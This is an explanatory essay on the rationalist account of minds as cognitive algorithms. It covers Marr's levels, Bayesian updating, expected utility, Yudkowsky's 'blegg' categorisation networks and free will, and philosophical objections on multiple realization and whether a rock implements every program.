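# Minds as cognitive algorithms: the rationalist account of how models of the world guide action

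## Background: computation, belief and goals

The early rationalists were a loose group of writers, active from roughly 2000 to 2015, around the American artificial-intelligence theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. They wrote mostly on two websites, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, about how people think, how they could think better and what a thinking machine would be like. Most of that writing rests on two claims. The first is that thinking is computation, meaning that a brain takes in information, processes it in steps and produces a belief, a feeling of certainty or a decision. The second is that accurate beliefs are useful because a system can treat them as a model of the world, predict the result of each available action and take the one that best serves its goals.

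A driver in an unfamiliar city has a flight to catch. Her street map shows a bridge through the centre and a ring road around it. She traces both routes, estimates how long each will take, and sets off on the faster one. To choose a route, she needs both the map, which describes the streets, and her wish to catch the flight, which gives her a destination. If the bridge has come down since the map was printed, the same goal and equally careful reasoning can lead her to a river she can't cross. The rationalists called a belief the "map" and the part of reality it is about the "territory". A world-model is information inside a system that the system can use to predict what will happen, including the results of each action it could take. What the driver has learned from the street map is a world-model because she can use it to predict her arrival time, but the printed map alone is not.

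### Algorithms and computation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* defines an algorithm as an explicit, step-by-step procedure for answering a question or solving a problem that takes no ingenuity to follow. Long division is an example. The computer scientist William Rapaport gives a stricter definition in *Will AI Succeed?* (2022), relative to an executor and a goal. An algorithm has finitely many instructions, the executor can carry out each one in a finite time and knows what to do next, and the procedure stops with the goal accomplished. The definition includes the executor because a driver can follow the instruction "turn left at the station" but a pocket calculator cannot.

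In the narrow sense, computation means carrying out such a procedure. The broadest sense listed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* is information processing. The classical theory requires this processing to be digital, while some other versions allow analog or hybrid machinery. The rationalists' claim needs only a fairly loose sense. A cognitive algorithm is a step-by-step process, in a brain or a machine, that turns inputs and stored information into beliefs, feelings of certainty or choices. When a driver watches traffic, for example, there must be steps between what she sees and what she comes to believe, and those steps must explain the belief. Her brain does not halt with an answer, which Rapaport's definition would require, and it is not expected to contain written instructions.

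The same algorithm can run on different materials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives silicon chips, neurons, and pulleys and levers as examples. Defenders of the computational theory of mind hold that the mind is literally a computing system, just as the heart is literally a pump. This does not imply that the mind is programmable, since most computing systems, even in theory, run one fixed procedure. Most defenders have never claimed that the brain is a general-purpose computer, so the objection that it is nothing like one does not count against their view.

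### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr gave the standard account of how two very different objects can run the same algorithm. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision*, Marr (1982) argued that understanding an information-processing device requires explaining it at three levels, using a supermarket cash register as his example.

The top level describes what the register computes, which is addition, and why. Marr derives the "why" from what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which goods reach the cashier, or on whether the shopper splits them into two piles and pays for each separately. Buying an item and returning it should leave the shopper's spending at zero. These conditions together define addition, so any register that satisfies them has to add, regardless of its mechanism.

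The middle level is how the computation is done. The designer picks a way of writing numbers and a procedure that works on numbers written that way. With decimal numerals, the register can add the rightmost digits first and carry when the sum passes 9. Thirty-seven can also be written as 100101 in binary or XXXVII in Roman numerals, and the choice of notation affects which tasks are easy. Powers of ten are easy to spot in decimal and powers of two in binary, while multiplication is laborious in Roman numerals.

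The bottom level is the physical machinery. A child adding on paper from right to left may be carrying out the same algorithm as the cash register's transistors. Marr also gives the example of a machine that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set. It plays noughts and crosses by a more or less standard algorithm that cannot lose.

The levels constrain each other only loosely. A body can grow nerve fibres easily, so a brain has vastly more connections than cells, while a conventional computer has about as many connections as gates. Brains therefore suit algorithms that do many things at once, but that still leaves many algorithms to choose from. There also need not be exactly three levels. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had counted four, with an extra one for the particular mechanisms an algorithm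 is committed to.

Marr came to this scheme out of disappointment with earlier work in neuroscience, including his own. He had proposed a theory of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in motor skill, but came to feel that even if it was correct, it would not help anyone program a mechanical arm. He thought the same of the discovery of single cells that respond to hands or, in frogs, to small dark moving objects, because an engineer who knows that a hand-detecting cell exists still does not know how to build one.

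Marr's own work on vision also shows that claims about the middle level can be wrong. He and Tomaso Poggio proposed an algorithm by which the brain might match the images from the two eyes. Experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain uses a different one, so they proposed a second algorithm, which the same kind of evidence supported. Their account of what the brain was computing did not change. A theorist can therefore be wrong about the steps even when the account of the task is right, and it takes experiments, often on the pattern of people's errors, to find this out.

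### Belief and choice

The driver has to decide both what to believe about the roads and what to do. The philosopher John Pollock argues in *Rational Cognition* that neither task reduces to the other, and he uses ties to show the difference. If two friends you trust equally disagree about whether it is raining, you should suspend judgement. But a donkey midway between two equally good bales of hay should pick one and eat. The rationalists call forming beliefs by methods that tend to make them accurate epistemic rationality, and choosing actions by methods that tend to achieve one's goals instrumental rationality.

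For belief, the standard rule carries the name of the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

H is a hypothesis and E is a piece of evidence. P(H), the prior, is the probability the reasoner assigns to H before learning E. P(E | H) is the probability of seeing E if H is true. P(E) is the probability of seeing E whether or not H is true, which equals P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not-H) × P(not-H). The result, P(H | E), is the probability the reasoner should assign to H after learning E.

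Suppose the driver is at first 10 percent confident that the bridge is closed. She then meets a long queue on the approach road. She would expect such a queue 80 percent of the time if the bridge were closed and 20 percent of the time if it were open. The probability of the queue, P(E), is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.26. Her new probability that the bridge is closed is 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31 percent.

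For choice, the corresponding rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, o is a possible outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent does a, and U(o) is the utility of o, a number for how much the agent values it. Σ means "add up over all the possible outcomes". Suppose catching the flight is worth 100 to the driver and missing it is worth 0. The bridge gets her there in time if it is open but not if it is closed, and the slow ring road gets her there in time on 80 percent of days. Before she saw the queue, the bridge had an expected utility of 90 and the ring road 80. After she saw it, the bridge's expected utility was only 69, so she took the ring road, even though her goal had not changed and she still thought the bridge was probably open.

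Pollock calls maximizing expected utility the central tenet of decision theory, and he distinguishes it from maximizing the utility one actually gets. A driver who takes a slower road because a bridge might be closed still chooses well on what she knows, even if the bridge turns out to have been open. Pollock admits that the rule did not seem obvious to him when he first learned it as an undergraduate. He thinks people come to accept it by working through examples, so its support rests partly on intuition.

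Both formulas belong at Marr's top level, the computational level. They specify the right answer, but not how a brain or a machine reaches it or how close it comes, so they can apply to real drivers even though drivers don't multiply decimals at the wheel.

She may not consult a model at all. Choice is model-based when a system predicts the results of its actions and compares them, as the driver did with her map. It is model-free when the system relies on stored responses, or on values it has learned from past success. A commuter who has driven to the same airport every Friday for years could carry a single number for each route and correct it after each trip:

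new value = old value + α × (result − old value)

The result is 100 for a flight caught and 0 for a flight missed, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1 that sets how much one trip changes the value. Suppose the bridge has a value of 90, the ring road 80, and α is 0.1. The city then closes the bridge. A model-based driver who hears the news on the radio changes route at once. The news doesn't affect a purely model-free commuter's choice, because his values change only with the results of his own trips. He misses a flight, and the value of the bridge drops to 81. He misses another, and it drops to about 73, which is below the ring road's 80, so on the third Friday he takes the ring road.

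Either method gives its user a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation. On an ordinary Friday the two drivers' policies may be identical, and an observer could not tell which method each was using by watching them drive. The observer would learn far more by changing the world, or the goal, and seeing who adapts without fresh practice. The rationalists' second claim is mainly about model-based choice, so it matters a good deal how much of skilled behaviour is model-based.

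### Forerunners

The idea that reasoning is calculation predates the computer by three centuries. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes described reason as reckoning, the adding and subtracting of consequences. He lacked rules exact enough for a machine to follow, which logicians from Gottlob Frege to Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell supplied around 1900. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1975) say that these logicians' systems made logic a game played with meaningless tokens under purely formal rules.

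In 1936, Alan Turing described a machine with a tape divided into cells, a scanner that reads one cell at a time, a finite number of internal states, and a table. Given the current state and the symbol under the scanner, the table determines whether the machine writes, erases or moves, and which state it enters next. Turing based the machine on human clerks doing sums on paper, and he argued that for any procedure on symbols that a person can carry out by rule, there is a machine of this type that can carry it out too. He also proved that one such machine, the universal machine, can imitate any other machine whose table is written on its tape.

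In a later paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) argued that it doesn't matter that computers and nervous systems both run on electricity, a similarity people had made much of. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design for a general-purpose computer, would have used wheels and cards instead. Turing also proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test, the imitation game, in which an interrogator puts typed questions to a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. The test depends only on the machine's answers and doesn't specify the algorithm that produces them. Turing's argument from universality covers only machines that move in distinct steps from one state to another, and he acknowledged that strictly speaking there are none, because everything really moves continuously. Whether a brain comes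 close enough to such a machine is an empirical question that no theorem settles.

Turing's contribution bears on the first of the rationalists' claims. The second owes more to Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) described three steps by which thought predicts events: a person translates something in the outside world into symbols, reasons from these to other symbols, and translates the results back into the world, for instance by building a bridge from a design. Machines already did this. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor used pulleys on levers to combine oscillations of different frequencies, and its output matched the height of the tide at a given place. The machine shared what Craik called a relation-structure with the tide, meaning that it worked in the same way in the respects that mattered, even though it looked nothing like the sea.

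Craik suggested that nervous systems model the world. An organism that carries a "small-scale model" of reality, and of its own possible actions, can try out alternatives in its head, choose the best and react to dangers before they arrive. He compared the advantage to that of an engineer who can test a bridge in thought, which saves the expense of building several and sending a train over each. Craik offered this as a hypothesis and called the evidence from anatomy and electrical recording scanty. He also insisted that any working model must break down somewhere, because it differs from the thing it imitates. Frank Ramsey, his predecessor at Cambridge, had already compared beliefs to maps by which we steer, and Craik added a guess about the mechanism.

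Psychology at the time was not receptive, at least in America. Behaviourists studied stimuli and responses and left out what came between. Ivan Pavlov, in Rapaport's example, recorded the bell and the dog's saliva without asking what process linked them. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, working with the programmer Cliff Shaw, set out to write such processes as programs. Their Logic Theorist of 1956 proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, and found a simpler proof than the book's for one of them. After that, researchers could write a theory of problem-solving as a program and run it to see whether it solved the problem.

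In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon turned this practice into a general hypothesis. A physical symbol system is a machine that holds structures of symbols and has processes for creating, changing and destroying them. They proposed that such a system has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action", and offered this as a claim about nature that evidence could overturn. The claim is stronger than the rationalists needed, because a neural network that learns to recognise faces may run an algorithm without containing symbol structures of the required type. Newell and Simon came closer to the rationalists' second claim when they said that a system's intelligence is its ability to achieve stated ends despite the variations and difficulties in its surroundings.

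### The early rationalists

Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. This small non-profit researched advanced AI and its dangers, and was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013. The blog Overcoming Bias started in 2006, with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main writers. LessWrong, a site where a wider community could post and argue, followed in 2009. Much of the discussion drew on psychologists' research into heuristics and biases, the mental shortcuts people use and the regular errors that come with them.

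Yudkowsky wrote the posts known as the Sequences between 2006 and 2009. An edited selection came out in 2015 as the ebook *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, with 333 essays in six books, according to Rob Bensinger's *Rationality*, the LessWrong community's page on the ebook. Bensinger also wrote the introductions to the six books. *Minds*, his introduction to the third book, addresses the reader as a mind "implemented on a human brain", which applies the vocabulary of Marr's bottom level to a person.

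That introduction also explains why a book about human reasoning has AI in its title. In his first post on Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky wrote that he had learned what he knew about rationality by wrestling with the problem of artificial general intelligence, a machine that can solve problems in any domain. A person learning to reason already has mental machinery to use, though he warned that it includes built-in support for rationalizing falsehoods. Someone building a mind has to start without that machinery, and so must understand rationality well enough to make a working rationalist "out of toothpicks and rubber bands".

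## Explaining a thought by the algorithm that produces it

Studying how existing minds go wrong is useful for building one, because mistakes often teach us more about how a mind works than correct answers do. In *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside* (2008), Yudkowsky starts with an argument he once witnessed about whether a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound. One person insisted that it does, like any other falling tree. The other asked how there could be a sound that no one hears.

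When two people argue over whether a tree that falls unheard makes a sound, the usual diagnosis is that one means vibrations in the air and the other means an experience of hearing. Yudkowsky accepts this, but asks why people get into such arguments at all, and why the argument seems to them to be about the tree. He answers by describing a process in the brain that would produce that impression. This is a cognitive reduction, which explains an idea or a puzzle by describing the mental process that produces it rather than by looking for a matching thing in the world. It follows naturally from the claim that thinking is running algorithms. If that is right, an algorithm also produces the feeling that a question is deep or unanswered, and one can ask which algorithm.

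### Blue eggs and red cubes

Yudkowsky's main example is a factory where a worker sorts objects coming off a conveyor belt. Most are either blue eggs, which he calls "bleggs", or red cubes, which he calls "rubes". Bleggs are typically furry, glow in the dark and contain vanadium. Rubes are typically smooth, contain palladium and don't glow. But about 2 percent of the blue eggs contain palladium, and these glow as reliably as the others.

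If the worker wants to know which bin to put one of these odd eggs in, she should treat it as a rube, because the factory sorts the objects for their metal. If she wants to know whether it will glow when she turns off the light, she should treat it as a blegg. In each case, "is it a blegg?" stands in for a more specific question. Once she has checked the egg's colour, shape, texture, glow and contents, she has no specific question left, but she may still feel like asking whether it is really a blegg.

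In a companion post, *Neural Categories*, Yudkowsky sketches two networks that could predict the features she hasn't checked from the ones she has. Both have a unit for each of the five features. A unit's level of activity represents the feature's value, such as positive for blue and negative for red. Activity passes between units along links.

Network 1 links each of its five features to every other, making 10 links. It learns by strengthening the link between two features whenever they occur together. When the network is given a furry, egg-shaped object in an unfamiliar reddish purple, activity spreads back and forth between its units until it settles, with the units for glowing and for vanadium both strongly positive. The network has then made the predictions one would make about a blegg, although it has no unit for bleggs.

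Network 2 has a sixth unit in the centre, for the category, and links each feature only to that unit, so it needs just 5 links. Activity flows from the features the worker has observed to the central unit, and from there to the features she hasn't observed, so the prediction takes a single step.

For n features, Network 1 needs n(n − 1)/2 links and Network 2 needs n. With 100 features, that is 4,950 links against 100. Network 1 can also oscillate, or settle too slowly to identify a tiger in time. It can count the same evidence twice, when a suspicion that an object glows raises the estimate that it contains vanadium, which in turn raises the estimate that it glows. Its advantage is that it can easily store some facts that cut across the categories, such as that red objects never glow even when they are furry and otherwise like bleggs. Yudkowsky doubts that this advantage outweighs the drawbacks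 for a brain with slow neurons. He says that neither network is biologically realistic, but guesses that the brain is closer to Network 2.

Once the worker has checked all five features, she has observed the value of every unit in Network 1. Network 2 has one more unit, whose value she can't observe because "blegg" is not a sixth feature she could look for. Yudkowsky proposes that, to someone whose brain is structured like Network 2, the extra unit feels like a question the facts have not answered.

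Some arithmetic shows what this unit does. Network 2 resembles what statisticians call a naive Bayes classifier, which assumes that once the category is known, the features carry no further information about each other. Its rule is:

P(blegg | f₁…f₅) / P(rube | f₁…f₅) = P(blegg) / P(rube) × Π P(fᵢ | blegg) / P(fᵢ | rube)

The left side is the odds that the object is a blegg given its features, f₁ to f₅, and Π means "multiply over all the features observed". Suppose bleggs and rubes are equally common, and each feature takes the value typical of its category 98 percent of the time. Every blegg-like feature multiplies the odds by 0.98 / 0.02, or 49, and every rube-like feature divides them by 49. For a furry blue egg that glows, the odds are 49⁴, or about 5.8 million to 1, and the worker can be about 98 percent confident of finding vanadium. If she opens it and finds palladium, the odds drop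 to 49³, or about 118,000 to 1. She can still calculate the odds that it is a blegg, but she has now observed all five features, so there are none left to predict from the category.

In a trained network of this kind, the five features and the strengths of the links determine the central unit's value, so Yudkowsky's argument is a little loose when it says the unit can still vary after all the features are known. But link strengths can differ from person to person, so two people can agree on every feature and still disagree about the category. The diagram therefore explains a dispute between two people better than it explains one person's sense that a question is open. For a question to feel open to one person, the evidence would have to be close to balanced, or the person would have to be unsure how to set the links.

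### The tree that nobody hears

Vibrations in the air and experiences of hearing nearly always occur together, so people can use the single category "sound" for both. When a tree falls in a deserted forest, there are vibrations but no hearing, and two people arguing about whether it makes a sound both know this. If one person's category depends mostly on vibrations and the other's mostly on hearing, their brains produce different answers.

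When you look at a green cup, you think you are seeing the cup itself, not a picture that your visual cortex has constructed. Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of categories, so it seems to each person that the tree simply does or does not make a sound, and neither experiences the disagreement as a difference between two brains. He makes the same point about Pluto, whose orbit, shape and mass astronomers know, though people still argue about whether it is a planet. He says that even the sensible reply, that it depends on how you define "planet", comes from a mind built like Network 2, because it would not occur to a mind built like Network 1 that there was anything left to define.

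This account fits the fact that such arguments tend to start when an object has only some of the features that usually go together. It also predicts that people can overlook a missing feature. If sea-blue objects never glowed, the worker probably wouldn't notice while they were scattered among a hundred other bleggs, but she might if someone showed her twenty of them together and switched off the light. Yudkowsky offers this as a plausible guess and reports no experiment.

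The textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* independently supports the idea that brains need categories. It says the relationship between the raw image of a face and the right way to behave towards that person is too complex to manage without intermediate categories. But in the textbook, many neural detectors together encode a complex category, whereas Yudkowsky drew a single unit. His explanation could still hold, because it needs only an internal state that represents the category and that no observation sets directly, and thousands of neurons could carry such a state as well as one.

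A cognitive reduction also doesn't have to show that its subject is unreal. People would have the same kind of argument about a fruit with 90 percent apple genes and 10 percent pear genes, and an account of how people classify fruit could explain that argument without suggesting that apples aren't real.

### "I could have done otherwise"

Free will is a harder case. In *Dissolving the Question*, Yudkowsky asks readers, as homework, what kind of algorithm, felt from the inside, would produce the debate about free will. He tells them not to argue about whether people have free will or whether it is compatible with determinism, the view that the past and the laws of physics fix everything that happens.

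His own answer, in *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008), starts from some of the earliest AI programs. A simple planner has a starting state, a goal state and a list of actions with their results. It can find a plan by building up a collection of states it has a way to reach. If it has a route from San Jose to San Francisco and another from San Francisco to Berkeley, it can label Berkeley "reachable" before anyone makes the trip. It automatically gives the actions themselves the same label, because otherwise the search could not begin.

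A good planner also labels some states as ruled out. Suppose the task is to cover a board of squares with dominoes, and you colour the squares alternately grey and yellow. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so if the board has more grey squares than yellow, you can rule out every arrangement without trying any.

Yudkowsky suggests that the human brain has an instinctive planner of this sort, and that its "reachable" label feels like "I could". To compare the bridge with the ring road, the driver with a flight to catch had to predict what would happen if she took each, which meant treating both as things she might do. A completely deterministic program would have to do the same. It will only ever give one answer, but it has to work through the alternatives to reach it, so each of them counts as open until it has finished.

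On Yudkowsky's account, the driver can still truthfully say "I could take the bridge" after learning that the universe is deterministic. She means that she knows a series of actions that would take her across if she wanted to go that way. Determinism implies only that what she will want is already settled. In the same sense, a man who would never choose to jump off a cliff could jump, even if it is physically impossible that he will. If the driver thinks determinism contradicts her planner's "reachable" label by ruling out every action except one, she is mistaking a label inside the planner for a feature of the world. Yudkowsky calls this the mind projection fallacy. His other example is a coin that has already landed. The coin is either heads or tails, and the probability of one half describes the guesser's ignorance.

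Choice is still real on this account. *Thou Art Physics* says that physics includes our decisions and "does not explain them away". The driver takes the ring road partly because of her reasoning.

The AI researcher John McCarthy had reached a similar view earlier. In *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002), he argued that the sensation of free will arises because a deterministic mechanism generates choices using a nondeterministic theory, and because people can observe the stage at which the mechanism has identified the options.

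The account has gaps. People say "I could have taken the train" even when they never considered it, so the label can't always be left over from an earlier search. Perhaps the brain runs a new search when the subject comes up, but Yudkowsky doesn't describe this extra step. Philosophers have also long objected to defining "could" as "would if I wanted to". A driver with a severe phobia of bridges would cross if she wanted to, but she may be unable to want to, so it seems odd to say that she could cross. This objection is a serious problem for a theory of when people are free, but less serious for Yudkowsky's theory, which is meant to explain where the feeling of freedom comes from.

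Some people remain unsatisfied for another reason. *Big Bots Don't Cry* (2025), a post on a computer-science blog, finds that computational accounts of free will and consciousness capture the properties we attribute to these concepts but miss our intuitive notion of them. By Yudkowsky's own standard, this reaction can't simply be dismissed.

### Why "an algorithm does it" is not enough

In *Dissolving the Question*, Yudkowsky complains that philosophers who meet a question like "do we have free will?" tend to argue for an answer, define the terms more carefully, or prove that the question is meaningless. Any of these responses might be correct and still leave a fact about psychology unexplained. Even if nobody has free will, for example, we would still need to explain what happens in the head of a person who thinks she does.

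Yudkowsky asks for an explanation of the illusion of free will that works like a stack trace, the record a programmer uses to see which part of a program called which. It should go step by step from what the brain takes in to the feeling of puzzlement, and no step should be as puzzling as the thing it helps to explain. Even if it were true that ancestors who believed in free will were more cheerful and had more children, an example Yudkowsky calls bogus, this would explain only why the brain creates the illusion, not how.

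Saying only that an algorithm produces our intuitions does not explain them. *How An Algorithm Feels*, a short reference page by Yudkowsky and Nesov, says such an answer "might as well be magic". The phrase "feels from inside" still became popular on LessWrong. *How some algorithms feel from inside* collects examples, including the claim that self-esteem is how a status calculation feels from inside. That might be true, but it leaves out the calculation's inputs and steps, and why the result should feel like self-esteem rather than hunger. The diagram of Network 2, despite its faults, does show which part is left over and when.

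In *Angry Atoms*, Yudkowsky tries to show how much detail it takes to explain a thought by the algorithm that produces it. His example is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computation and is told that anger consists of tiny billiard balls. Billiard balls push things, and the hunter-gatherer would not see how they could hold a grudge or plan to put scorpions in someone's tent. Adding that neurons "process information" would not help, because the phrase only names what needs to be explained.

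A chess program can choose a move by purely mechanical steps. For each legal move, it lists the opponent's possible replies, then its own replies to those, and so on as far as it can. It scores the final positions, perhaps just by counting pieces, and works backwards, assuming that each side will choose its best move. Then it plays the move with the best result. The transistors that carry out these steps don't need to resemble chess pieces. A planner for everyday life could predict and score outcomes in the same way. A drug that altered the scoring could make the planner choose more aggressive actions, which suggests how alcohol makes people pick fights.

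Yudkowsky's explanation here is only a sketch, and it covers angry behaviour but not what anger feels like. One reader asked under the post whether there was any reason to believe that the brain explicitly represents utility functions. Another replied that the idea applies to any process with clear preferences over outcomes, which is a weaker claim.

Yudkowsky says that a successful cognitive reduction leaves no sense of an unanswered question, so any lingering dissatisfaction means there is more to do. This works better as a warning than as a test of success because, as he concedes, people can believe they are done and be wrong. Finding out whether a brain actually follows the proposed steps still requires the sort of experiment that led Marr to give up his first theory of how the two eyes' images are matched.

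### When "rational" means something

If thinking consists of algorithms, people can judge the algorithms as well as the beliefs they produce. Yudkowsky argues in *Rationality: Appreciating Cognitive Algorithms* (2012) that we need the word "rational" only for judging the algorithms. His test is to delete the word and see whether the sentence loses anything. "It's rational to believe the sky is blue" becomes "the sky is blue". A book on "rational dieting" is a book in favour of a particular diet. Usually, he says, "optimal" or "true" would work as well.

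Some sentences cannot be shortened, such as "It is rational to believe more strongly in hypotheses that make successful predictions" and "It is irrational to chase sunk costs", which means continuing with something because of what you have already spent on it. You can only restate them in other words, for instance by saying that people who chase sunk costs achieve less of what they want. The sentences that survive this test describe methods, for forming beliefs in the first case and for choosing actions in the second.

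Yudkowsky applies this to a dispute about astrology. Michel Gauquelin claimed that the position of Mars at a person's birth was connected with becoming a famous athlete. Critics accused CSICOP, a committee that investigated paranormal claims, of agreeing to a test and then inventing reasons to reject the result when it favoured him. Yudkowsky is confident that Gauquelin's astrology was wrong, so on his view the committee's conclusion was correct. But if the accusation is fair, the committee's method was irrational, because rejecting unwelcome results protects false beliefs as well as true ones.

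The deletions lose more meaning than Yudkowsky suggests. One commenter on the post pointed out that you can like the paleo diet because it lets you eat bacon all day, without caring whether it is healthy, so "I like the paleo diet" doesn't mean the same thing as a claim about health. Yudkowsky's parallel exercise for "true" and "I believe" has the same problem. Another commenter took "I believe the Democrats will win" to express much less confidence than "the Democrats will win". The shorter sentences therefore lose information about tastes and degrees of confidence, but not about a method of thinking, so these objections don't refute his main point. Yudkowsky described the definition as a deliberate narrowing that he thought useful. It is a recommendation about how to use the word, and it presupposes that there is a fact about which method a person's brain is following.

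### What a chip and a set of Tinkertoys share

Critics have attacked that presupposition from two directions. *The poverty of reductionism* (2008), by a blogger who had been arguing with reductionists on Overcoming Bias, questions whether calling the mind an algorithm counts as a reduction if a chip and a set of Tinkertoys can run the same algorithm but have nothing physical in common. The blogger accepts that every mind has some physical basis and doesn't believe in spirits. But algorithms seem to be like squareness. You can make a square from pencils or iron bars, and a perfect simulation of every particle in them would not reveal the square unless something in the simulation could recognise squares.

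Philosophers know this as the problem of multiple realization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* traces it to Hilary Putnam's 1967 argument against the theory that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state. Mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain. If the theory were true, they would all share some physical and chemical state that occurs exactly when they are in pain. Putnam thought this almost certainly false because their nervous systems are so different.

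Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, generalised the argument with an example from economics. Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good, is about monetary exchanges, which people have made with strings of wampum, with dollar bills and by signing cheques. Each exchange is a physical event, but a physical description of them all would be a long list of unrelated things joined by "or", and no law of physics would contain that list. Fodor concluded that every event in economics or psychology can be physical even though the laws of those sciences don't translate into laws of physics.

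The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn that illustrates what a purely physical description would miss. An American pedestrian sees a car accident, rushes to a phone and dials 9, then 1. Anyone who knows what he saw and what he wants can predict that he will dial another 1. But a nervous system can learn an emergency number, recognise an accident or move a finger in countless ways, so someone who looked only at nerves and muscles would miss the pattern that connects them.

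Yudkowsky has to deny very little of this, judging by what he means by "reductionism" in *Reductionism* (2008). An engineer's computer model of a Boeing 747 may contain nothing that represents a quark, yet the aeroplane is still made of quarks. People use different models at different scales because they can't calculate the behaviour of every particle. He defines reductionism as the denial that wings and lift are causes in the world over and above the particles. Fodor could agree with that. Yudkowsky's argument counts against a stronger doctrine, that every law of psychology has a counterpart in physics.

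David Lewis gave part of the answer to the blogger's remaining question, what the reduction has achieved, by comparing the problem to a lottery. The winning number can be both 03 and 61 without contradiction if one is this week's number and the other last week's. Likewise, pain could be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. In physics, the temperature of a gas is the average kinetic energy of its molecules, while temperature in a solid or a plasma is something different, yet scientists still regard this as a textbook reduction. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that such "local" reductions, each restricted to one type of structure, are the normal kind in science.

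In his 1998 book *Mind in a Physical World*, Kim later worked out a version that suits algorithms better, which he called functional reduction. The first step is to define a thing by the job it does. The second is to find what does that job in a particular system and explain how. Biologists defined a gene as whatever passes on inherited characteristics, found that DNA does this, and worked out the mechanism. For addition, Marr's conditions on a shopper's bill define the job. An engineer can show how transistors meet those conditions, and someone else can show how wooden rods do. Both machines do the job, but each has its own complete physical explanation, so nobody has to find a physical ingredient that they share. Kim did not think that this would work for the felt quality of experience.

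The extent of multiple realization is also easy to exaggerate. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* treats it as an empirical question to be decided case by case, with memory probably multiply realizable and water not. If brains that do the same job turned out to do it in much the same way, the objection would be weaker. Cognitive reduction would be unaffected, because it depends on what the steps are, not on how many materials could carry them out.

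But Yudkowsky's reply raises a problem, because he says that levels of description belong to our maps and not to the territory. A reader of *Reductionism* asked whether the mind of a cognitive scientist would then exist only in the mind of a cognitive scientist. If "this brain is running Network 2" is just a convenient way to describe a collection of particles, it is hard to see what would make it more correct than some other description.

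### Can a rock run any program?

Putnam turned this worry into an argument in his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock sits in the sun for four minutes. The rock warms slightly and outside forces disturb its atoms, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. If we call its states in the four minutes r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄, and define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄", then the rock has gone through A, B, A, B, as the program requires. The same trick works for any program of this simple type and for almost any object. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program.

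If this is right, the claim that the brain runs an algorithm is true but uninformative, because the brain and the skull would both run every other algorithm too. Nobody could explain the argument about the falling tree by saying that people have Network 2 in their heads, because they would also have Network 1.

David Chalmers replied in a 1996 paper, *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, that a program specifies what would happen in situations that never arise as well as in those that do. A cash register that has just added 3 and 4 would have shown 9 if the cashier had keyed in 5 and 4. Putnam's labels cover only what the rock actually did, so they capture one run of the program and not the program itself.

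Chalmers found that this condition was too weak. If an object contains something that works as a clock, moving reliably through a series of states, and something that works as a dial, staying wherever it is set, then a clever enough labelling can satisfy the condition for any simple program that takes no input. He therefore added a requirement for computations whose states have many components, as most interesting ones do. A physical system carries out such a computation only if it has a separate physical part for each component, and those parts affect one another as the program specifies, including in cases that never come up. To run Network 2, a rock would need six parts, five of which influenced the sixth and responded to it in the right way, and there is no reason to expect an ordinary rock to have them.

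Searle anticipated part of this: he thought that a stricter definition of computation might well exclude the wall, but maintained that nothing is a computer except relative to someone who treats it as one. A person does have to decide which physical states count as which symbols, just as a person has to decide whether to measure a table in feet or metres. But on Chalmers's definition, whether any such assignment would satisfy the conditions depends on how the object's parts affect each other, which an observer does not decide. This also explains what Tinkertoys and chips have in common better than an appeal to convenient descriptions does, because they share a pattern of cause and effect that exists in the territory.

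An object can still run more than one algorithm at a time, as a computer does when it runs a spreadsheet on top of an operating system. So the definition doesn't identify the algorithm behind a particular thought, but it makes different proposals testable. If the worker's brain were organised like Network 2, silencing the cells that represent "blegg" would stop her from predicting an object's glow from its colour. A brain organised like Network 1 would have no such cells.

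## How an accurate model of the world helps a system reach its goals

The factory worker can use her category "blegg" to predict, before she turns off the light, that an egg will glow, but the prediction is useful to her only if it helps her get something she wants. The rationalists' second claim is about how predicting the world helps people achieve their goals. Yudkowsky (2002) made an early version of this claim in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a paper on how to build a general AI. He argued that intelligence is an evolutionary advantage because it lets us model, predict and manipulate reality. He described four links between a model and the thing it models, which he called bindings, each harder to achieve than the one before.

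### Four links between a model and the world

Suppose a driver has to cross a river to reach an airport by nine o'clock, and her car has a navigation program. A camera at the bridge sends the program a count of the cars waiting to cross. If the number in the program's memory rises and falls with the length of the queue, the program has a sensory binding, which means that something in its model corresponds to something in the world.

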